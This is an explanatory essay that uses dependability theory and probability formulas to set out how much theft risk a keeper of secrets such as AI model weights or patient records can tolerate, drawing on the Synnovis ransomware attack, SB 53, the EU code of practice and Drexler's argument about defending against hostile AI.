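A developer can hide a watermark in a model's weights by changing many of the numbers very slightly in a secret pattern. The watermark can record the date and data centre a copy came from without noticeably affecting the model. In experiments, such a watermark survived the kind of further training a thief might do to adapt the model, but the researchers did not test it against deliberate removal. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said the Mistral model that leaked in 2024 carried a watermark.

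A watermark can show a developer that a model on the internet is its own, reveal which customer or machine it came from, and serve as evidence in court, but it does not retrieve the stolen copy. Mistral could use a watermark because the leaker had published the file. If a foreign intelligence service runs a stolen model on its own computers, the owner cannot examine that copy.

California and the European Union have both made rules that mention weight theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish an account of how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer. They must report a theft to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering it, but only if it has caused death or injury. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Its signatories, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agree to say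 which attackers their security is meant to stop, and to send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days of learning that someone has taken their weights. Both kinds of report go to officials, not the public, so the public record of weight thefts, which is now empty, could stay empty even if a developer lost its weights and complied with both sets of rules.

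## How much failure a keeper of secrets can tolerate

No AI developer expects to keep out every attacker, and no sensible bank or hospital does either, so each has to decide how many successful attacks it can tolerate. That number depends, more than most people would guess, on whether the victim can repair the damage.

### Counting outages and counting thefts

Take a company that suffers disruptive attacks at an average rate of λ a year (the Greek letter lambda) and needs an average time R to repair each one. Between the end of one repair and the next attack, it runs normally for an average of 1/λ years. A full cycle therefore lasts 1/λ + R, and the company is out of action for R of it. The share of time it loses is

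R / (1/λ + R) = λR / (1 + λR)

A company that suffers two attacks a year and takes three days to repair each has a λR of 2 × 3/365, or 0.0164. It loses 1.6 per cent of its time, about six days a year. A company that suffers twelve attacks a year and repairs each in half a day loses the same share, because only the product of λ and R matters. A defender who can't reduce the number of attacks can therefore do just as well by repairing faster.

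Let λ be the theft rate, the expected number of successful thefts of one particular secret each year. The owner wants the secret to stay exclusive for its whole shelf life of T years, and a single theft ends that exclusivity. The calculation has no term corresponding to R.

To find the chance of getting through T years without a theft, divide the period into n short steps, each with a chance of λT/n that a theft happens. The chance of avoiding one in every step is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the steps get shorter, this approaches

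e^(−λT)

At an average of two thefts a year, a secret has a 13.5 per cent chance (e^(−2)) of lasting one year. The company in the first example was attacked just as often but was still operating 98 per cent of the time.

The formula also gives the highest theft rate a keeper can tolerate. For a 95 per cent chance of keeping the secret, λT can be at most 0.051, so the average gap between thefts has to be at least 19.5 times the shelf life.

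| Shelf life | Chance of lasting that long at two thefts a year | Highest theft rate that gives a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 96% | One in 4.5 months |
| One year | 13.5% | One in 19.5 years |
| Ten years | About 1 in 500 million | One in 195 years |
| Fifty years | Practically none | One in 975 years |

Quite poor security can be enough to protect a company's results in the week before it announces them. A secret that must last ten years needs much better security. If thefts happen once every ten years on average, it has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting that long, and an organisation that loses secrets at that rate can be 95 per cent sure of keeping a new one for only about six months.

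The 95 per cent target is a choice. An owner who wants a 99 per cent chance of keeping a secret for ten years can accept one theft in about 1,000 years, and one who is content with an even chance can accept one in 14 years.

Open-weight models seem to catch up with closed ones in three to ten months. A developer that wants a 95 per cent chance of keeping a model's weights exclusive for six months can therefore accept about one theft every ten years. At that rate, if it replaced the model every six months, it would have only a 36 per cent chance of avoiding theft for a decade. If a model had a dangerous ability that no open model matched for ten years, a 95 per cent chance of keeping it exclusive for that long would require a rate of no more than one theft every 195 years.

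### States that a system cannot leave

The reasoning comes from dependability theory, the branch of engineering that studies how systems fail and recover. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines an outage as the period when a system delivers incorrect service, and restoration as its return to correct service. It counts a system as dependable if it avoids failures that are "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable", so a system that fails occasionally can still qualify. The paper includes confidentiality but says that, for reasons of space, it doesn't give the topic the attention it deserves.

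Availability is the share of time a system works, and reliability is the chance that it works without a break for a given period. An online shop mostly needs availability, but an aircraft's flight controls need reliability because a failure in flight can cause a crash that later repairs cannot undo.

Trivedi, Kim and colleagues, in *Dependability and Security Models* (2009), distinguish reliability from availability in terms of states. An engineer lists the states a system can be in and the rates at which it moves between them. A reliability model must have at least one absorbing state, which the system can enter but never leave, and an availability model has none. The formula e^(−λT) is the simplest reliability model, with two states, "exclusive" and "stolen", and no way back from the second.

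One of their examples, a network of small sensors, has both kinds of state. An attacker who captures a sensor gets the secret key inside it, but the sensor returns to its original state once the owner revokes that key and assigns a new one. If the attacker compromises enough sensors before the owner can replace their keys, the whole network enters a failed state that, in the model, cannot be repaired. A stolen password can be replaced like a captured sensor's key, but the information in a stolen clearance file cannot.

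In *A method for modeling and quantifying the security attributes of intrusion tolerant systems*, Madan, Goševa-Popstojanova and colleagues (2004) made both calculations for a system designed to keep working during a break-in. They first allowed the system to recover and calculated its long-run availability. They then added absorbing states, which the system cannot leave, and calculated the mean time until security failed for good. If the theft rate is a constant λ, that mean is 1/λ, so the rule in the table is equivalent to requiring a mean time to failure of 19.5 shelf lives.

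Measuring confidentiality in the same way as availability can be badly misleading. Trivedi and colleagues describe a flaw that let outsiders browse the files on a Microsoft web server, and calculate "steady-state confidentiality" as the share of time the server is neither in a failed state nor compromised without detection. By that measure, a server that leaks for one day a year scores 99.7 per cent, even though one day is enough time to copy every file on it.

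### What an extra copy does

If several sites hold the same secret, their theft rates add. Suppose a head office would lose a file once in 50 years on average, a rate of 0.02 a year. The file has an 82 per cent chance of staying exclusive for ten years. If four branch offices with the same security each get a copy, the total rate is 0.1 a year and the chance drops to 37 per cent.

One poorly secured site can add more risk than all the others combined. A secret kept in a vault with a theft rate of 0.005 a year has a 95 per cent chance of lasting ten years. If a second copy is kept on a contractor's laptop that thieves get into once every five years on average, the total rate rises to 0.205 a year and the chance falls to 13 per cent.

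Extra copies improve availability. If two independent sites are each down 1.6 per cent of the time, or about six days a year, both are down together about 0.026 per cent of the time, or about two hours a year. But the second site also doubles the theft rate. Avižienis and colleagues list availability and confidentiality among the properties that conflict, so designers have to trade one against the other.

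Encryption avoids part of the trade-off between keeping more copies and risking theft. An owner can spread encrypted copies widely and either keep the key in very few places or split it by secret sharing. The extra copies then add little to the theft rate as long as the encryption holds.

Adding the offices' break-in rates also assumes that the break-ins are separate. If one administrator's password opens all five offices, a single intrusion counts five times in the sum, which overstates the rate. But the same password lets one attacker shut down all five, so the spare copies do less to protect availability.

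### Grading the loss

The survival formula counts a theft on the last day of a secret's life the same as one on the first, which overstates the loss from later thefts. If the secret's value is spread evenly over its shelf life, a theft halfway through destroys only half of that value.

At time t the secret is still exclusive with probability e^(−λt). Averaging that over the whole shelf life gives the share of the value that the owner can expect to keep, and the rest is the expected loss:

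1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

| Expected thefts during the shelf life (λT) | Chance of no theft | Expected share of value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 9% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 57% |
| 20 | Practically none | 95% |

When λT, the expected number of thefts over a secret's useful life, is 0.2, the chance of a theft is 18 per cent. A theft comes on average about halfway through that life, so the expected loss is about 9 per cent of the secret's value. Even an owner who can expect two thefts keeps 43 per cent of the value on average, because a theft, though irreversible, does not take away the value gained before it.

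The limit on the loss can be lower still if the theft gives a rival only a short head start. Suppose a rival steals a ten-year secret that it would have worked out for itself in one year. The owner then loses at most a tenth of the secret's value, and with λT at 2 the expected loss to that rival is under 9 per cent instead of 57.

The result also depends on when the value arrives. A bid for another company is worth hiding almost entirely because of the day the bidder announces it, so any earlier theft costs nearly everything, and the expected loss at λT = 0.2 is the full 18 per cent. Other secrets fade by a steady percentage, quickly at first and then more slowly. If their value lasts L years on average, the expected share lost is

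λL / (1 + λL)

This is the outage formula with L in place of R. A secret that stays valuable for three days on average and is open to two thefts a year loses 1.6 per cent of its value, just as the company lost 1.6 per cent of its time. Ageing limits the loss from theft as repair limits the loss from an outage, but an owner can hire more people to repair a server and can seldom make a secret age faster. If L is ten years, the loss at the same rate of theft is 95 per cent.

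For a secret that does its harm in a single use, such as a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, the chance of no theft at all is a better guide than any of these averages. That chance is e^(−λT), where T is the time until defences are ready.

### An outage that could not be undone

The outage formula leaves out any harm that remains after the repair. On 3 June 2024 a Russian ransomware gang attacked Synnovis, which tests blood for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. The attack delayed more than 11,000 outpatient appointments and planned procedures (NHS England, *Synnovis cyber incident*, 2025). The two worst-hit hospital trusts could not match donated blood to individual patients, so they had to use O-type blood (NHS England, *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*). Synnovis had fully restored its services by December 2024.

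One patient at King's College Hospital died unexpectedly during the attack. A year later, the hospital trust confirmed that the attack had contributed to the death, according to Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025). In a statement quoted by Manx Radio, the trust said its investigation had found several factors, including "a long wait for a blood test result". The charity Patient Safety Learning reported that a wider review of harm to patients covered three hospital groups, family doctors in six boroughs and two mental health trusts.

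A death, like a leaked secret, cannot be undone, so a hospital's risk calculation resembles that of a keeper of secrets. If a hospital has an average of λ outages a year, and each has a chance p of doing irreversible harm, the chance of avoiding such harm for T years is e^(−λpT). A hospital group that averages one outage like this every ten years, with an even chance each time that it contributes to a death, has a 37 per cent chance of going 20 years without such a death.

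The distinction is whether money and time can reverse the harm. Theft usually causes harm that they can't reverse, and an outage sometimes does. Quick repair still helps a hospital, because restoring a laboratory in three weeks instead of six months delays fewer tests, which lowers p.

The gang had also copied files from Synnovis, and it published them on 20 June 2024. Synnovis obtained an injunction against anyone using or republishing them. Its investigators took more than a year to find out what the files contained, because the data was fragmentary and unstructured. In November 2025, eleven months after the laboratories were fully back at work, Synnovis was still telling hospitals and clinics that they were affected. Each then had to work out which patients to warn.

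### Cheap thefts and expensive outages

Outages may also cost more than thefts in plain money. A column in ISACA's *Information Security Matters*, from a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, argues that the economic cost of forced downtime overwhelms that of other cyberattacks. Its example is Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company that ransomware fully or partly shut down for about a week in May 2021. The column assumes that the company could still move half its fuel, and puts the lost revenue at more than $9 million. (Half of seven days' revenue, at the $3.62 million a day that the column gives, would be nearer $12.7 million.)

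For an ordinary company the column is probably right. Maersk's lost business ran to hundreds of millions of dollars, and few firms own a file worth that much to a thief. But the comparison tends to overstate downtime relative to theft, because a company can count the days it was closed, while the losses from a theft build up over years and often fall on someone else. It also compares typical attacks, and thefts of model weights or clearance files aren't typical.

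Many thefts do seem to do their victims little harm. Few people whose records were in the OPM files ever made an identity-theft claim. An owner can allow for this by counting only thefts by people who can and will use what they take. If that is one theft in ten, the owner of a ten-year secret can tolerate a theft every 19.5 years instead of every 195.

The adjustment is reasonable for a factory's process, which few rivals could operate. It is much riskier for anything a thief can pass on, because the one thief in ten who can use the material may get it from the other nine. It is riskier still when the thief would hide the benefit, as an intelligence service would.

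### How far to trust a theft rate

All these results depend on λ, whose value nobody knows. In *Model-Based Evaluation* (2004), Nicol, Sanders and Trivedi regard this as the main obstacle to applying dependability methods to security. Disks and power supplies fail by accident, at rates engineers can measure, but attackers act on purpose, their successes are linked to one another, and they learn. Nicol and colleagues call building and checking good probability models of attacks an open problem.

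A clean record is poor evidence of a low rate of theft. A developer with a true rate of 0.3 thefts a year, or three a decade, would still have a 5 per cent chance of going ten years without one. To rule out any rate above one theft in 195 years by the same standard, it would need a clean record of nearly 600 years. Some thefts may also go undetected, since OPM and SK Telecom both took a long time to notice intruders. Outages are easier to learn from because customers complain about every one.

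Attackers also learn, so the rate of theft is not constant, and the calculation should use the integral of the rate over the whole period instead of λT. If the rate starts at one theft in 200 years and doubles every two years, a secret that must be kept for ten years has a 64 per cent chance of surviving, compared with 95 per cent if the rate stayed at its starting value.

Doubt about the estimate limits how safe an owner can claim to be. An owner might be 90 per cent sure that the theft rate is one in 1,000 years, but think that if this is wrong, the rate is one in two years. The chance of getting through ten years without a theft is then 0.9 × 99 per cent plus 0.1 × 0.7 per cent, or about 89 per cent. Strengthening the defences that the owner already trusts can't raise that above about 90 per cent. The owner could raise it further by looking for a mistake in the estimate, for instance by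 paying skilled outsiders to try to steal the file.

Nicol and colleagues suggest varying a guessed rate to see how the answer changes. Some conclusions hold whatever the rate. Doubling the number of equally secure sites doubles the theft rate, whether it began at one in ten years or one in a thousand, and halving a secret's shelf life doubles the theft rate its keeper can tolerate. The formulas are much better for comparing two ways of keeping a secret than for predicting whether either will work.

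### A well-prepared world and its secrets

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a well-prepared world could withstand hostile AI agents, even ones far more intelligent than people. He expects advanced AI to consist of many services, each doing a limited task, and thinks people could use these services for defence before any dangerous agent appeared.

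In preparation, AI systems would first compete as attackers and defenders to find the best possible attacks and the defences that stop them. Governments or other institutions would then build those defences early and in generous quantities. After that, they would monitor what potentially hostile actors could physically do and use physical measures to stop any threat. To leave a margin for error, the simulated contests would make the physics more favourable to the attackers and give the defenders a large advantage in quantity.

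Drexler also borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "superpower", an ability that one party has to a far greater degree than the rest of the world combined. If defenders have similar abilities, "mere superintelligence would not confer superpowers".

The claim is about conquest by physical means, and the argument for it does not discuss secrets. A theft of model weights would weaken the claim less than one might expect, because the thief would match the developer without gaining a monopoly. Much of Drexler's defence also consists of things that nobody can copy over a network, such as sensors, factories and large numbers of chips.

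Secrets do matter at several points. The defences would have to keep working after an enemy had read the plans. Cryptographers have designed ciphers that way since the nineteenth century, keeping only the keys secret, which the user can change. Drexler points to an operating system whose makers have proved its security mathematically. A defender could safely publish a design like that, but a proof about software does not protect against an employee who takes a bribe.

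The contests between attackers and defenders would also produce a catalogue of the best attacks anyone could devise. It would be among the most dangerous documents in the world until the matching defences were in place. If building them took three years, a 95 per cent chance of keeping the catalogue secret for that long would require an average of less than one theft every 58 years. Few institutions could show that they had achieved that rate.

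Finally, the preparation has to come before hostile actors get comparable AI, and theft is one way for them to get it early. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. This is compatible with Drexler's claim, which is conditional on the defences being ready, but a stolen model with dangerous biological skills could do harm well before they are.

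Drexler's proposed monitoring of potential attackers would create a new store of sensitive information, much as the US government's background checks did. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler proposes arrangements that let rivals check particular facts about one another without seeing the rest. Software could remove sensitive details, limit the number and kind of questions, and allow access only for set periods or with several parties' permission. These limits would reduce what any one thief could take. Drexler also acknowledges that nobody can be sure what rivals have secretly developed or acquired.

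Drexler calls the 2019 argument an abstract sketch that raises more questions than it can explore. Its most useful suggestion about secrets is to build defences that work even if the secrets get out.

### Holding less, for less time, in fewer places

The theft formulas suggest some cheap remedies, the cheapest of which is not to hold the information. A clinic that takes in 10,000 patient records a year and keeps each for ten years always holds 100,000. If a thief copies them all once in 20 years, the clinic loses an average of 5,000 records a year. If it kept each record for two years, it would lose an average of 1,000 with the same security. With a smaller, tidier store, Synnovis would also have found out sooner whose data the gang had taken.

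Deletion helps most with information that stays sensitive longest. If a file will be sensitive for 30 years and its owner keeps it all that time in a system with a theft rate of 0.05 a year, it has a 78 per cent chance of being stolen. If the owner deletes it after two years, the chance is under 10 per cent. The owner also has to delete any backups, because they can still be stolen.

Sometimes files can't be deleted, because doctors need old records and the government may need to look again at an old background check. Moving such files off the network still lowers λ, but makes them slower to access. The keeper can also reduce the number of sites that hold copies, since an office or supplier that asks for one can often make do with an interface that returns only answers, like the one RAND recommends for model weights.

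The timing of defensive spending matters too. The theft rate is roughly a product:

λ = attempts a year × chance of getting in × chance of reaching the secret × chance of copying it out before anyone intervenes

With 50 serious attempts a year and chances of 10, 10 and 20 per cent, λ is 0.1, or an average of one theft every ten years. A secret that must last ten years needs a rate about 20 times lower. The owner could achieve this by cutting each of the three chances to a little over a third of its value, for instance with hardware login keys, a separate network for the secret and a limit on outgoing traffic. This is usually more realistic than making any one barrier 20 times better, if the barriers don't all depend on the same administrator.

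Detection affects only the last of the three chances, and only until the copy is complete. For outages, halving the repair time is worth as much as halving the number of attacks. Once a file has been stolen, no spending can change any of the four numbers for that file.
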